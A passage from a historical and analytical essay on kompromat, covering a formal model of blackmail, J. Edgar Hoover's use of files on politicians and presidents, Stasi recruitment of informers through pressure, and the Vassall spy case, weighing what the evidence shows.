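The kompromat must be damaging enough to deter the chief from lying, but not so damaging that the risk of a leak makes him refuse the job. With invented values of C = 1, b = 0.8 and G = 0.2, a leak risk of 10 per cent lets the leader use any kompromat with a damage value between about 0.67 and 2. At 30 per cent, the value would have to be at least 0.86 to deter him from lying and at most 0.67 for him to take the job, so no kompromat would work.

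This qualifies a claim by Diego Gambetta, a scholar of criminal networks, that worse secrets bind people more tightly. Hübert and Little point out that he had in mind people who cannot leave. If people can leave and secrets sometimes leak, a very bad secret may prevent the relationship from starting. Both sides would prefer the mildest kompromat that still keeps the chief honest.

The second model concerns what outsiders think. If everybody knows a leader controls his officials with kompromat, taking a post already makes a person look guilty, so releasing the file does less harm. Suppose outsiders believe that 20 per cent of his appointees are compromised. Releasing the file on one of them raises their belief that this person is compromised from 20 per cent to 100. If they already believed that 90 per cent were compromised, it would rise by only ten points. So the threat remains effective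 only if the leader also appoints enough people with clean records. Those people share the bad reputation and will want higher pay for it.

Hübert and Little avoid the problem of credibility by assuming that the leader is indifferent between releasing the material and keeping it, and that he does whichever best encourages honesty. That may be reasonable for a dictator who can easily replace his police chief, but less so for one whose police chief knows his secrets. They do, however, report a similar trade-off when each side has material on the other. They also take the material as given, whereas in the system that Choy describes, some rulers let officials break the law in order to have something to use against them.

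### A policy of never paying

If the holder of compromising material is sure that a target will never obey, threatening him is pointless and releasing the material only hurts the holder. A reputation for never paying could therefore prevent blackmail. Schelling stressed that obstinacy protects people only if the holder knows about it before he commits himself to the threat. Being out of town when the threat arrives does not help if he has already committed. Being truly unable to comply is better still. At Yale, a rule against changing recorded grades protected instructors from pressure, and the secret ballot protects voters because they cannot prove how they voted. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of quotations from his 1960 book, includes his remark that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail could also protect potential victims.

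If a holder tests the policy, the deputy minister who refuses a demand of 15 takes an expected loss of 60 instead of 35. A ministry with hundreds of vulnerable staff might accept the extra loss of 25, since deterring just two later demands of 15 would more than make up for it. She cannot reason that way if exposure would end her career, because she would have no later threats to deter. The holder can work this out too, so he has little reason to believe her vow. Like him, she now has to convince the other side that she will do something that won't be worth doing when the time comes.

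A holder with many other targets may gain more from ruining her than from her obedience, and if she refuses publicly, she gives him the audience he usually lacks. She could confess before he acts, but that replaces a likely loss with a certain one, so it makes sense only if confessing would harm her much less than exposure by someone else. Her employer can do more for her. If the ministry promised to keep employing anyone who reported a threat, and this cut her loss from exposure to 30, the limit would fall to 12 and she could safely refuse the demand of 15.

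### What to look for in a historical case

What a target gives up by obeying, D, is visible when he acts against his own record or interests soon after a demand. A vote he had promised years earlier is not evidence of blackmail, because he gave up nothing by casting it. To estimate L, the loss from exposure, a historian can look at what happened to other people exposed for the same secret at the same time. If employers in the 1950s dismissed most of the people whom the FBI reported to them as homosexual, an official with that secret had a lot to lose.

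Evidence for r would include earlier releases that followed refusals, or preparations such as a drafted article and a willing editor. *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?* (Nalepa and Sonin, 2020) models the use of old secret-police files in new democracies. In the model, a blackmailer releases material if and only if the politician fails to give way to some extent. If real holders of such material behave like this, their releases should cluster after refusals and rarely expose targets who complied. It also matters whether the target knew about the earlier cases, which a diary or a letter to a lawyer might show.

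To judge whether a target could expect obedience to keep the material secret, it helps to know how many people had access to it and what happened to other targets who obeyed. Each of Montesinos's cameramen raised the risk of a leak for everyone on the tapes, but this could affect a politician's decision only if he knew about the cameramen. A dated record of demands would show whether the holder kept making new ones. If a target obeyed twice and then refused a third demand that was no larger, he had probably realised that the demands would not stop.

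An official who did what the agency wanted without receiving a demand may have feared the file it kept on him, or he may simply have agreed with the agency. The best sign of fear would be a change in his behaviour soon after he learned of the file, especially if colleagues who shared his views but had no file behaved as before.

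## Hoover's files and elected officials

When Hoover learned something damaging about a politician, he often sent someone to let the politician know. William Sullivan, who rose to be the FBI's third-ranking official, described the routine to the journalist Ronald Kessler, who recounts it in The Washington Times (2022). Agents working on another case would pick up a story about, say, a senator's daughter. Hoover then sent one of his "errand boys" to tell the senator that the bureau had learned of it by chance and thought the senator would want to know. The visitor asked for nothing, but Sullivan said Hoover controlled the senator from then on.

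Lawrence Heim described the same visits. He worked in the Crime Records Division, the FBI office that dealt with Congress and the press. Heim said that if the Washington police had evidence that a member of Congress was homosexual, the messenger would tell him in confidence that the police and some FBI informants knew, and that he should be aware of it for his own good. Heim added that nobody had ever claimed to have been blackmailed. But as Kessler points out, victims of blackmail would have kept quiet, so the lack of complaints supports neither account.

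After such a visit, the member knew that the bureau had the story and had so far kept it private, but he did not know what would change that. The safest course was to avoid annoying Hoover at all, which might mean giving up more than Hoover would have dared to ask for. Yet the messenger had said only what an honest policeman might say, since a politician whose secret has reached the police and their informants is open to blackmail by others. Some members may have been sincerely grateful for the warning.

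### Three cases

The clearest written evidence of the technique is a 1960 memo that Time described when the Justice Department released summaries of Hoover's office file. Four arrested prostitutes had admitted that an official procured their services at that year's Democratic National Convention. Hoover made sure that the official heard about it, and then noted, "He appreciated receiving allegations." The note shows that the official received the warning and that Hoover took an interest in his reaction. But the FBI deleted the official's name, so readers of the summary could not check how he treated the bureau afterwards.

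Kessler relies on another memo, from June 1958, in which the head of the Washington field office passed on gossip that a congressman's wife had had two affairs before her marriage and had more recently tried to start a third with a man who declined. Hoover thanked him and called it "certainly thoughtful" to report matters of current interest. John McDermott, who later ran that field office, told Kessler that this was a way of putting congressmen on notice so that they would meet the bureau's needs and keep Hoover in power.

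That may have been the general practice, but neither letter mentions telling the congressman anything. Mark Felt gave a more mundane explanation for such letters in testimony cited in the Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*. He said that heads of field offices could send Hoover "personal tidbits" to curry favour with him, and that he had once done so himself. An ambitious subordinate would have written the 1958 letter whether or not Hoover had any use for it.

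In the third case, in the early 1960s, Cartha DeLoach, the FBI's liaison with Congress, was pressing for an additional appropriation for the bureau's new headquarters. Roy Elson had reservations. He was the administrative assistant to Carl Hayden, the Arizona senator who chaired the Appropriations Committee. By Elson's account, DeLoach hinted at information about Elson's private life that might disturb the senator. Elson was married and seeing more than one other woman, so he had no doubt what DeLoach meant. He proposed that they talk to Hayden, who had probably heard everything about him already, and told DeLoach to bring any photographs he had. DeLoach backed off and said he was only joking.

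Elson could call DeLoach's bluff because he thought disclosure to his employer would do him little harm. The hint was also vague enough for DeLoach to withdraw it without having failed to carry out a threat, so the refusal did no visible damage to the bureau's reputation. Elson is the only source for the story, which he told decades later and which reflects well on him. Even if true, it does not show that pressure produced the money, because Hayden already supported the building and, Elson said, always gave the bureau more than it needed.

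### What members of Congress feared

The FBI prepared a memo on every newly elected governor and member of Congress. Its Crime Records Division told field offices to send in public information about each of them, along with anything else the offices had on file. Thomas Bishop, a former head of the division, testified on 2 December 1975 that it used these memos for "congressional liaison", which included "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI". The day before, according to Tiernan's summary of the hearing, John Mohr had told a House subcommittee that members appeared in the ordinary investigative files if, for instance, they had broken a federal law or written to the bureau. He also denied that Hoover kept files for political purposes. Bishop's account is more convincing because it describes a standing instruction that covered members who had done neither of those things.

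Most of the memos were probably tame. In *Lack of Oversight*, a history of the FBI's relations with Congress, Stockham (2011) quotes the explanation that L. Patrick Gray, Hoover's successor, gave Senator Sam Ervin after ending the programme in 1972. Gray said the memos were briefing notes for officials about to call on new members, drawn from newspapers, campaign literature and city directories as well as information the bureau already had. Gray was defending his agency, but a similar document supports his account. After seven senators criticised the bombing of North Vietnam in 1967, the White House asked the FBI what it had on them. It was told, among other things, that George McGovern had spoken at a rally of a pacifist group and that Senator Clark had called the FBI a major threat to America.

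But a member could not know how innocuous his own memo was. The Church Committee found a widespread belief in Congress that the bureau had information on everybody there. Representative Andrew Young testified that new members heard at their orientation that seven agencies kept files on their private lives. The belief outlasted Hoover, who had died eight months before Young entered the House in January 1973.

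The strongest testimony about fear comes from Hale Boggs, the House majority leader. In a speech on 22 April 1971, he blamed "our very fear of speaking out" for the growth of tyranny and said fear of surveillance could compromise public men as effectively as surveillance itself. Boggs knew his colleagues well, and he said this while Hoover was still in office. But he was attacking the bureau, and in the passages the committee quotes, he doesn't name any member who kept silent or any vote that fear changed.

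### What presidents received, and what they gave away

Hoover's material on John F. Kennedy went back to the Second World War. In early 1942 the FBI suspected Inga Arvad, a Danish journalist in Washington, of spying for Germany. Agents bugged her hotel room in Charleston, South Carolina, when Kennedy, then a 24-year-old naval officer, came to see her. The recordings showed that the two were having an affair, but the agents found no evidence of espionage. Hoover kept the Arvad papers in his office file. According to the list by Theoharis and Schipper, they were in the same drawer as folders on Kennedy, his father and his brother Robert.

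Within days of winning the presidency in 1960, Kennedy announced that Hoover would stay. The recordings of him with Arvad may have influenced the decision. But he had also just won one of the closest elections in American history, and dismissing a popular official would have been a poor way to begin. He might well have kept Hoover even if the recordings had not existed.

Once the Kennedys were in office, Hoover treated them much as he treated senators. He wrote to Robert Kennedy, who as attorney general was nominally his superior, that a source had reported a group's plans to publish allegations about the president's personal life. Kennedy got a useful warning, but he also learned that the bureau was hearing such things about his brother.

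More often, Hoover sent presidents gossip about other people. Truman's military aide got a report on a former Roosevelt adviser who was trying to influence appointments. Hoover told Eisenhower's staff that Eleanor Roosevelt planned a reception for the head of a civil rights group, and he sent Johnson's staff a summary of the bureau's files on a playwright who had satirised Johnson. He volunteered all these reports, to presidents of both parties. Francis Biddle, attorney general under Roosevelt, admitted in his memoirs that he had enjoyed hearing about the weaknesses of his fellow cabinet members, and added that Hoover knew how to flatter a superior.

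In August 1964, a special FBI squad at the Democratic convention gave President Johnson's White House the plans of delegates who were challenging the party's official Mississippi delegation. One agent remembered DeLoach discussing the president's "image" on the telephone with a White House aide, then telling the agents that the call might have sounded a little political but did the bureau no harm. In the last weeks of the campaign, Johnson's aide Bill Moyers asked the FBI to search its files for everyone employed in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate.

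Favours of this kind gave a president a reason to keep Hoover, but they also gave Hoover evidence against the president. In January 1967 Marvin Watson, another Johnson aide, asked for information on officials who had helped to investigate Bobby Baker, a former Johnson assistant, including any links they had with Robert Kennedy. Watson said the president wanted no record of the request. DeLoach wrote a memo anyway, and later explained that he thought any White House instruction should be a matter of record. Whatever his motive, the bureau now had proof that the president had used it against people connected with a political rival and had tried to hide it, though the bureau had also compromised itself by doing the work.

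The president could still give Hoover orders. In 1968 the White House wanted to know whom Spiro Agnew, the Republican vice-presidential candidate, or someone with him had telephoned from Albuquerque. DeLoach refused to contact the telephone company late at night, and Johnson came on the line to remind him that the president was commander in chief. Hoover told DeLoach to keep refusing, but ordered the check the next day. If Hoover's files had given him a secure hold over Johnson, he could have continued to refuse.

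### Nixon's failure to remove Hoover

By the autumn of 1971 President Nixon wanted Hoover, then 76, to retire, and had already raised the subject with him. On 8 October Nixon told his attorney general, John Mitchell, that Hoover had offered to resign if the president thought his presence would really harm the coming election campaign, and had then talked about his support in Congress. Nixon took this as a polite refusal. His account appears in the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Conversation No. 587-3*, a transcript of part of the meeting.

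Mitchell had brought Hoover up because of a quarrel over wiretap records. Between 1969 and 1971 the FBI had tapped three newsmen and fourteen government officials for the White House, supposedly to trace leaks of classified information. Sullivan, whom Hoover had since forced out, had passed the logs to Robert Mardian, an assistant attorney general, and the White House believed it now had every copy. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic adviser, said Hoover felt insecure without them, because they gave him "leverage with Mitchell and with you" and because they were illegal. Nixon wondered why Hoover had no copy of his own. Ehrlichman answered that if he had one, "he'll beat you over the head with it."

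Few surviving documents show so plainly a president's advisers discussing what Hoover could do with a file. The file recorded something Nixon's own government had done, not old sexual gossip from Hoover's cabinets. Nixon worried that Hoover might "leave with a blast" but doubted it because he thought Hoover too patriotic, and Mitchell agreed that Hoover would not attack them. They seem to have thought it possible but unlikely that he would release the file. Nixon also said that dismissing Hoover would cause a public uproar, and that if Hoover went, he had to go of his own accord.

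On 25 October Nixon discussed the problem again with Ehrlichman, after reading a paper by G. Gordon Liddy, a former FBI agent on the White House staff. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting in the Oval Office*, he said that Hoover might be a man who would "pull down the temple with him, including me". Nixon immediately added that he did not think Hoover would want to, though people often quote the line as proof of blackmail. He spent far more of the conversation on the danger of a Senate fight over confirming a successor, which he called insurmountable. He proposed that Hoover announce at once that he would resign after the 1972 election, so that nobody would have to choose a successor during the campaign. Hoover died in office in May 1972.

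Nixon did not dismiss Hoover even after the White House had taken the wiretap logs, and the reasons he gave were mostly about elections and the Senate. This suggests that fear of the logs was not the main thing protecting Hoover, though he could still have talked about the taps without the papers.

Sullivan worried Nixon more directly that day. Ehrlichman explained that Sullivan had carried out the president's instructions for the secret taps. "Will he rat on us?" Nixon asked. Ehrlichman said it depended on how they treated him, and Nixon replied that they had better do something for him. Neither man mentioned any threat by Sullivan, but they knew what he knew, and within a minute or two they were discussing which job to give him. This is a clear example of silent leverage, held by an ousted subordinate who had no files left.

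According to Ehrlichman, Sullivan wanted vindication after Hoover had "bounced" him, so he had a motive to describe Hoover's methods in the worst light. Sullivan's account of the visits to senators is credible mainly because Heim's account and the 1960 memo agree with it.

### How much of Hoover's power the files explain

Historians have to explain why Congress gave Hoover nearly all the money he asked for and hardly supervised him, and why presidents kept him on long after the normal retirement age. In 1964, Johnson exempted him from mandatory retirement at 70, the age he reached on 1 January 1965.

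The list of folders in Hoover's surviving office file refutes the strongest claim about it, Kessler's view that Hoover's staff clearly gathered it solely for blackmail. The file has folders on politicians' private lives, but also on a television series about the FBI, the attack on Pearl Harbor and a conference of federal prosecutors. Time noted papers in which Hoover resisted pressure to investigate Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate of 1940, because people would accuse the FBI of a political inquiry. Kessler's interviews are much better evidence than his reading of the file. They establish that FBI officials warned members of Congress about their secrets and that some of those officials expected the members to comply as a result.

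Theoharis saw Hoover as an indirect blackmailer who relied on unspoken leverage. The Nation put it more bluntly in its obituary of Theoharis, writing that Hoover kept records of the intimate lives of members of Congress to use as blackmail when he saw a need. The indirect version fits the documents better, because nobody has found an explicit demand from Hoover.

Beverly Gage's biography *G-Man* (2022) argues that Hoover lasted because he had support from above and below. Her argument is about his tenure, though Kessler treats it as a denial that the blackmail happened. Evidence that Hoover frightened some senators does not show that he would have lost his job otherwise.

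Stockham, who wrote his dissertation under Theoharis, gives the fullest account of why Congress was so compliant. Members shared Hoover's anti-communism, and their voters admired him. Many believed that supervising the bureau was the attorney general's job and left it to him. The FBI also secretly supplied information to congressional committees hunting for communists, which helped the careers of senators such as Joseph McCarthy and Pat McCarran. If a committee let its source become known, the bureau stopped supplying it. Senators who relied on this information therefore had good reason to please Hoover even if they had nothing to hide in their private lives.

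Hearings on the FBI's budget became ceremonial, and members boasted of giving the bureau every penny it requested, which people acting under threat do not usually do. Stockham lists members' fear for their political and personal lives among the reasons they held back, but he could not measure it. The memos on individual members were mostly unavailable to him, and he had received only about a third of the FBI's file on the House Appropriations Committee. Blackmail plays a small part in his study partly because of these gaps.

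Congressional oversight of the Bureau was weak before Hoover could threaten anyone with his files and remained weak after he died. In 1919 and 1920, federal agents rounded up thousands of suspected radicals in the Palmer Raids. Congress held hearings on the abuses and debated procedure but passed no law to restrain the Bureau of Investigation. Hoover was not yet its director and had not yet begun his office file. In the mid-1970s, Congress uncovered far worse abuses and again failed to pass effective legislation. However, the thorough investigations of 1975 began only after Hoover's death. Stockham thinks that members were less afraid of the FBI without him, though by then the Watergate scandal had also made them more willing to challenge the executive.

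Congress did not always give the bureau what it wanted. From 1953 to 1955 the Eisenhower administration asked for a law allowing prosecutors to use wiretap evidence in national security cases. Hoover wanted the attorney general to authorise the taps, while many members wanted judges to do it. In May 1953 FBI officials prepared a memo of derogatory information on eight federal judges, for possible off-the-record use with members of Congress. Hoover himself complained to Representative Kenneth Keating about the character and subversive associations of some judges. The bureau wanted the gossip to persuade Congress that judges could not be trusted with secrets, but Congress passed no wiretap law.

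Hoover could tolerate this defeat, since the FBI went on tapping telephones under presidential orders and the Justice Department had said it preferred no law to one requiring court permission. Still, the defeat is evidence against the idea that he could command votes whenever he liked. A new law needs majorities in both houses, and most members had nothing to fear from a memo about their speeches.

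A few committee chairmen can prevent an investigation by declining to hold hearings, so Hoover did not need to frighten a majority of Congress, or even many members. The files probably had their greatest effect on the occasional member who might have become a serious critic but decided it wasn't worth the risk. Hoover's popularity and the beliefs he shared with members are enough to explain their support for the FBI's budgets. They explain the lack of critics less well, because even a popular official would normally have made more enemies willing to criticize him openly over 48 years in office. Some members had other reasons to keep quiet. The Church Committee found that some had known of improper activities without objecting, and had even prodded the agencies into questionable ones.

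### Whether a file ever changed a vote

None of these cases shows a member of Congress changing a vote because of what Hoover had on him. Documents and witnesses establish that the bureau collected the material and delivered warnings, and Boggs said openly that members were afraid, but any claim that the fear altered a particular decision is an inference. Elson's case comes closest because it involves a target, a hint and a specific sum of money, but he refused, and his senator was on the bureau's side anyway.

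The best-documented effect of FBI surveillance on legislation came from learning legislators' intentions, not from blackmailing them. In 1961 the Kennedy administration wanted a new law on sugar import quotas, and a foreign government was lobbying against it. Robert Kennedy authorised wiretaps on lobbyists and officials, and the FBI bugged a New York hotel room where the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee met foreign representatives. The White House learned who was wavering and what the other side planned. In an internal 1966 memo, the FBI concluded that the taps had undoubtedly "contributed heavily" to the administration's success in passing the law, though the bureau was praising its own work and may have exaggerated.

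The 1960 memo about the convention could still provide a better test. A historian who knew the official's name could compare how he dealt with the FBI before and after the warning, and how similar officials behaved without one. Time pointed out that the names remained in the original papers. When Theoharis's edition appeared in 1990, more than a dozen folders were still listed only as "Unidentified".

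## Recruiting informers and spies with compromising material

The Stasi counted how many of its informers had felt pressured, which nobody can do for the politicians whom Hoover's visitors frightened. Its managers wanted to know why people agreed to inform and whether frightened informers were any use. Manfred Hempel, a Stasi major, asked informers themselves for his classified doctoral dissertation at the ministry's own law school, *Die Wirksamkeit moralischer Faktoren im Verhalten der Bürger der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik* (1967). He found that officers had rarely blackmailed anyone, but that nearly half the informers had felt pressure anyway.

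### From selection to pledge

Helmut Müller-Enbergs, writing in the volume by Henke and Engelmann, describes the steps that Stasi directives required for recruiting an informer. The officer first decided what he needed an informer for, then looked for someone suitable. He secretly investigated the candidate, including her career, her relationships and anything that might lead her to cooperate. Next he made contact and tried to win her trust over several conversations. If these went well, he wrote a proposal, which his superior had to approve. At the recruitment meeting, the candidate normally promised to cooperate, in writing or aloud, chose a cover name and received a first task. The Stasi kept checking her in secret afterwards, and she never learned that it called her an "unofficial collaborator".

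Recruiting an informer known as "Stephana" took the Stasi almost a year. In October 1984 Captain Wolfram Lehmann of the Potsdam district office was looking for someone who could find out what the local Catholic clergy intended and help play them off against one another. Stephana had come to the Stasi's attention when it questioned her as a witness. Lehmann identified her relatives and collected a copy of her personnel file from work, notes of her talks with the city council, and other informers' reports about her. By September 1985 she was telling him about Catholic young people in Potsdam. She agreed to inform that October, on condition that he fully respect her religious feelings. Her first task was to list the Catholic clergy working in the city.

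Lehmann's proposal gave two motives for Stephana's future work: common interests and "making amends" for a breach of the law. Müller-Enbergs mentions no threat, and the account Stephana gave him in 1995 largely matches the officer's report. But an officer who invites someone to make amends for an offence also reveals that he knows about it. She could have accepted out of real regret or because she wondered what would happen to the case if she refused, and the phrase "making amends" is consistent with both.

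### The three official grounds

Every proposal to recruit an informer had to state a ground. In the 1960s the three grounds were political conviction, material interest and compromising material. Officers had gentler names for them by January 1980, when the Stasi's last general rules on informers, the *Richtlinie 1/79 für die Arbeit mit Inoffiziellen Mitarbeitern* (1979), took effect. The third had become the wish to make amends. Miller (1997), in *The Stasi legacy*, discusses informers' motives under these later headings. She interviewed ten former informers in 1994 and 1995, including one with the cover name Stephana.

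Officers were to make candidates feel, as far as possible, that their decision was free and well considered, according to the notes that the German archive publishes with Hempel's dissertation. This approach went with the new name. Officers assumed that candidates would weigh the effort, benefit and risk. An open threat would have undermined the sense of free choice, but candidates who felt free to choose could still be afraid.

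The MfS's *Kommentar Richtlinie 2/79* (1980), a commentary on the foreign intelligence branch's rules for recruiting abroad, is blunter. It defines compromising circumstances as facts whose disclosure would endanger, or at least badly damage, a person's standing, reputation or livelihood. Officers could find such facts or deliberately create them. The danger of disclosure had to force the target to carry out tasks to protect his own interests, and he had to have no way of evading it. Officers were to judge the likely effect by studying the target's personality and family, as well as "bourgeois" ideas of law and morality, since the same photograph could ruin some targets but only annoy others.

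In practice the grounds for recruitment overlapped. Bernd Schäfer, in Henke and Engelmann, describes how officers prepared to approach people in the Catholic Church. They opened a preliminary file, collected whatever compromising details they could, and used these to choose a pretext for the first conversation. The pretext varied from person to person, and officers had a saying for this, "100 informers, 100 methods". It might be blackmail over an offence or a private misfortune, an offer to solve a problem with another state office, or a pretended concern for the safety of church art.

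### What Hempel asked, and whom

Hempel's 1967 study of informers, carried out within the Stasi, was fairly careful. After trial surveys in Cottbus and Dresden, he drew his main sample at random from informers in the Potsdam district. He wrote one questionnaire for the informers and another for the officers who ran them. He compared the sample with the wider body of informers on characteristics such as age and occupation, and found no difference larger than 2.3 per cent. Five months later he asked a tenth of the respondents some of the questions again, and their answers had not changed significantly.

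In Hempel's classification of the answers, pressure or compulsion was a main motive for 23.4 per cent of informers and at least a lesser one for 45 per cent. Informers could have several motives, and four others were more common as main motives: seeing that society needed the work (60.5 per cent), moral duty (49.1 per cent), practical aims in life (36.9 per cent) and personal advantage (27.4 per cent).

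Yet officers had used compromising material to pressure only 2.5 per cent of the sample. Even if all of those people felt pressured, about 17 others felt pressured for each person an officer had pressured. Hempel told his colleagues that they were wrong to look for fear only among people they had blackmailed.

He quoted some informers whom officers had approached through their political convictions. One agreed to avoid difficulties. Another was in an awkward personal situation and agreed without thinking, "out of fear of possible consequences". A third, respondent N 64, was shocked and believed that the Stasi wanted to pin something on him. He still half believed this for some time after learning the real reason for the approach.

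Respondent N 64 also appears elsewhere in the dissertation, among the informers whom Hempel quotes as examples of political commitment. There he says that he belonged to the ruling party, felt responsible for the state and agreed "without hesitation". Unless Hempel mixed up his numbers, the same man gave both answers. Both could be true, since a loyal party member might well agree at once and also be frightened when the secret police asked to see him. But an officer filling in a form would have written "conviction", and a historian who had only the form would not know about the fear.

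### A threat that nobody had to make

Hempel blamed the gap on the informers, who he thought had misjudged the work of the security organs or misunderstood what they were agreeing to. As a Stasi major, he had an interest in that explanation. An East German in the 1960s who thought he might lose his job or his child's place at university if he refused the secret police was not obviously wrong, and he had no safe way to find out.

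It seems more likely that the agency's reputation was the main source of pressure. Long before any officer rang the doorbell, the Stasi had shaped what people expected to happen if they refused. The officer therefore did not have to collect kompromat on the candidate, make a threat that she might repeat to others, or decide what to do if she defied it. He could be polite throughout and honestly report that he had persuaded her.

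However, the 45 per cent may include people who had nothing to hide, so it does not strictly measure silent leverage. "Difficulties" could mean arrest or a blocked career as easily as the exposure of a secret. Hempel's category combines all these fears, so his survey shows that a feared agency gets compliance without making threats, but not how much its files contributed.

Moral disapproval did not protect people from recruitment either. Hempel reports that 15.5 per cent of the recruits questioned said they had considered the Stasi's work morally bad before they agreed to take part.

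### Why fear did not last

Hempel advised that pressure, compulsion and fear do not, as a rule, produce lasting conformity. Informers with such motives, he wrote, could more easily cause trouble for the collaboration, and officers had to handle them with special care to get reliable work. He had some evidence that these informers felt differently about their work. Of those recruited with compromising material, 53.8 per cent called it honourable, compared with 79.1 per cent of those recruited through conviction and 87.5 per cent of those recruited through material interest.

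The last group was probably tiny. Hempel's percentages would fit as few as 13 people, seven of whom called the work honourable, so two or three different answers would have changed the result considerably. The direction is still plausible. It is perhaps more surprising that about half of the people the Stasi had recruited this way told it their work was honourable. Some may have come to believe it, since a task is easier to live with if one thinks it worthwhile. Others presumably told the agency what they knew it wanted to hear.

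Doubts faded among informers in general. In the sample, 50.2 per cent said they had had moral qualms at first, and 28.6 per cent said they still did. Hempel found that members of the ruling party were the least likely to still have qualms, at 18.4 per cent, compared with a third of those who belonged to no party. But the informers were answering the secret police, and it was much safer to admit to past doubts than to current ones.

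### How far to trust the figures

The dissertation's two supervisors were the head of the law school's institute of psychology and Colonel J. Michelberger, who headed the Stasi in the Potsdam district, where Hempel carried out the main survey. The officers who filled in the questionnaires were therefore Michelberger's subordinates, and they had good reason to describe their informers as willing. An officer who had frightened someone into signing could record that the person had signed out of conviction, and the 2.5 per cent would then not include the case.

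Hempel partly recognised this problem and advised readers to treat unfavourable results as minimum values and favourable ones as maximum values. He also reported that officers rated their informers' honesty at 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 7, and offered this as evidence that the answers were true. This is weak evidence, because an officer who rated his own informers as dishonest would have been criticising his own work.

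Hempel also does not seem to have considered how surveying only people who were then working for the Stasi could affect his figure. If blackmailed recruits quit sooner than others, as his conclusion implies, many had already left by 1967, and the share among everyone the Stasi ever recruited was higher than 2.5 per cent. According to the archive's notes to Hempel, officers used coercion comparatively often in the 1950s and 1960s, exploiting private emergencies and fear as well as compromising material. The survey's timing may help to explain why he found very little blackmail at the end of that period. Another reason may be that "coercion" in the notes covers much more than the use of kompromat.

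The history of the Stasi's directives makes it plausible that recruiters used more coercion in the 1950s. After the uprising of June 1953, which its informers had failed to predict, the Stasi set out to recruit in bulk. By August 1954 its leaders had calculated that at the current pace, half of all East Germans would have been informers at some point by 1963. Many officers had little training, so the 1952 directive gave them model documents and examples of bad practice, and advised against using "Judas" as a cover name. The 1958 directive added a method called "gradual drawing-in" and put more weight on the conversations before recruitment, as Müller-Enbergs recounts in Henke and Engelmann. Officers rushing to meet a quota had more reason to use threats than those who could spend a year on a candidate.

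Later research, including Müller-Enbergs's, gives the same order of motives as Hempel. The archive that publishes Hempel puts ideals first, material gain second and blackmail last. Much of this research also relies on what Stasi officers wrote down, so it is not an independent check on Hempel. Both of his figures are probably too low, but the 45 per cent is more convincing than the 2.5 per cent because it was unwelcome to the people who produced it.

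### The cheap way out

A candidate could make himself useless to the Stasi by telling other people about the approach, because an informer was only useful if the people around him did not know. He could mention to his colleagues that the Stasi had been to see him, without defying anyone or revealing any secret of his own. The Stasi called this loss of secrecy "deconspiration", and its rules listed it among the reasons for ending work with an informer, along with dishonesty and a refusal to cooperate.

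Targets could escape recruitment by telling others about the Stasi's approach, because a target who had talked was no longer useful as a secret informer. A politician blackmailed for a vote doesn't have the same escape, since the vote is worth just as much to the blackmailer even if the threat becomes public, as long as the politician still casts it.

Schäfer writes that the Catholic Church repeatedly instructed its staff to report any Stasi approach at once to the bishop or another cleric, and to tell the officer that they had done so. This was meant to end the contact, and for a long time it apparently did. By the 1980s the Stasi had partly adapted. When the Dresden priest Günter Hanisch told an officer that he would have to inform his bishop, the officer replied that the ministry had no objection to his doing his duty. The Stasi later registered Hanisch as an informer under the name "Dom".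 In another Dresden case, in 1984, the Stasi's plan allowed the candidate to tell his bishop, but it led to only a single conversation.

The Stasi could be this relaxed because it had lowered its demands. It usually stopped requiring a written pledge from Catholic clergy, and often stopped requiring secrecy too. It settled for regular talks in which an officer might learn something or exert a little influence. A clergyman could now tell his bishop about the contact without ending it, though such contacts were much less useful to the Stasi.

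Many frightened people agreed to inform, which is strange if talking about the recruitment attempt carried so little risk. Some probably didn't know that talking would work. A candidate who thought the Stasi all-powerful would also have expected it to find out and punish him, and the officer would have told him to keep quiet. Talking was safest for people with nothing to hide, who probably made up a large part of Hempel's 45 per cent. Someone who had committed an offence could still be prosecuted after talking had made him useless as an informer. Until the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, he could also escape to the West.

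Hempel's main survey included only people who had agreed to become informers, so it could not show how many candidates refused. His figure of 2.5 per cent is the share of successful recruitments that involved blackmail, and it does not show how often blackmail failed.

### Vassall and the American spies

The KGB photographed John Vassall with other men in Moscow, and some months later its officers showed him the pictures and threatened him with exposure. Sex between men was a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union, and a scandal would have ended his career. He gave them documents from the British naval attaché's office, and after he went home in 1956 he kept spying for years from the Admiralty in London. The police arrested him in September 1962, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

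If Vassall had told his superiors about the approach, he would have had to explain the photographs, and they would probably have sent him home and dismissed him. The KGB had put him in the situation that the Stasi's foreign branch later described, one with no means of evasion. After his first delivery, he had espionage to hide as well as his private life, and the KGB could have ruined him without using the photographs.

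Even so, the case does not prove that fear alone can keep a spy at work for seven years, because the KGB also paid Vassall. The money let him live in a smart London flat that he could not have afforded on his salary. He later had an interest in stressing the blackmail, which made him look like a victim, rather than the money, which made him look greedy. He was probably both, and the KGB evidently thought that the photographs were not enough to keep him spying.

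American cases suggest that coercion like Vassall's was unusual. The Pentagon's Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) compiled a database of Americans caught spying since 1947, and Katherine Herbig and Martin Wiskoff analysed 150 of them in a 2002 report. Most had volunteered, money was the most common motive, and only a small share had been coerced. In a later update, Herbig found that divided loyalties had overtaken money as the most common motive among spies who began after 1990.

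Most of the spies in the database volunteered, so nobody can have blackmailed them into starting. The low share of coercion is also credible because a spy on trial has good reason to say that someone forced him. But the database leaves out anyone who reported a threat to a security officer, just as Hempel's sample leaves out the people who refused. So foreign services may have tried to blackmail Americans much more often than they succeeded.

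### Why handlers preferred money and conviction

An informer's work is hard to supervise. In the late 1980s the roughly 12,000 Stasi officers who ran informers had about 14 each, and they were not present for the conversations their informers reported. An informer who resented his officer could leave out an important remark and report only trivia, and the officer would have had difficulty telling this from an uneventful week. A threat can make someone attend a meeting, but it is much less effective at making him notice things and volunteer them. Threats are better suited to demands that the person making them can check, such as a vote or a particular document.

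A 1973 research report from the Stasi's law school, quoted by Müller-Enbergs, asked officers to show informers honest respect as comrades-in-arms on the secret front. It called love of the work with them the "most effective Chekist weapon" (a Chekist was a secret policeman in the Soviet tradition). Officers did not always live up to this, but there was a practical reason for it. According to the archive's notes to Hempel, collaborations lasted six to ten years on average, or longer, and it was hard to depend for that long on an informer who hated the officer.

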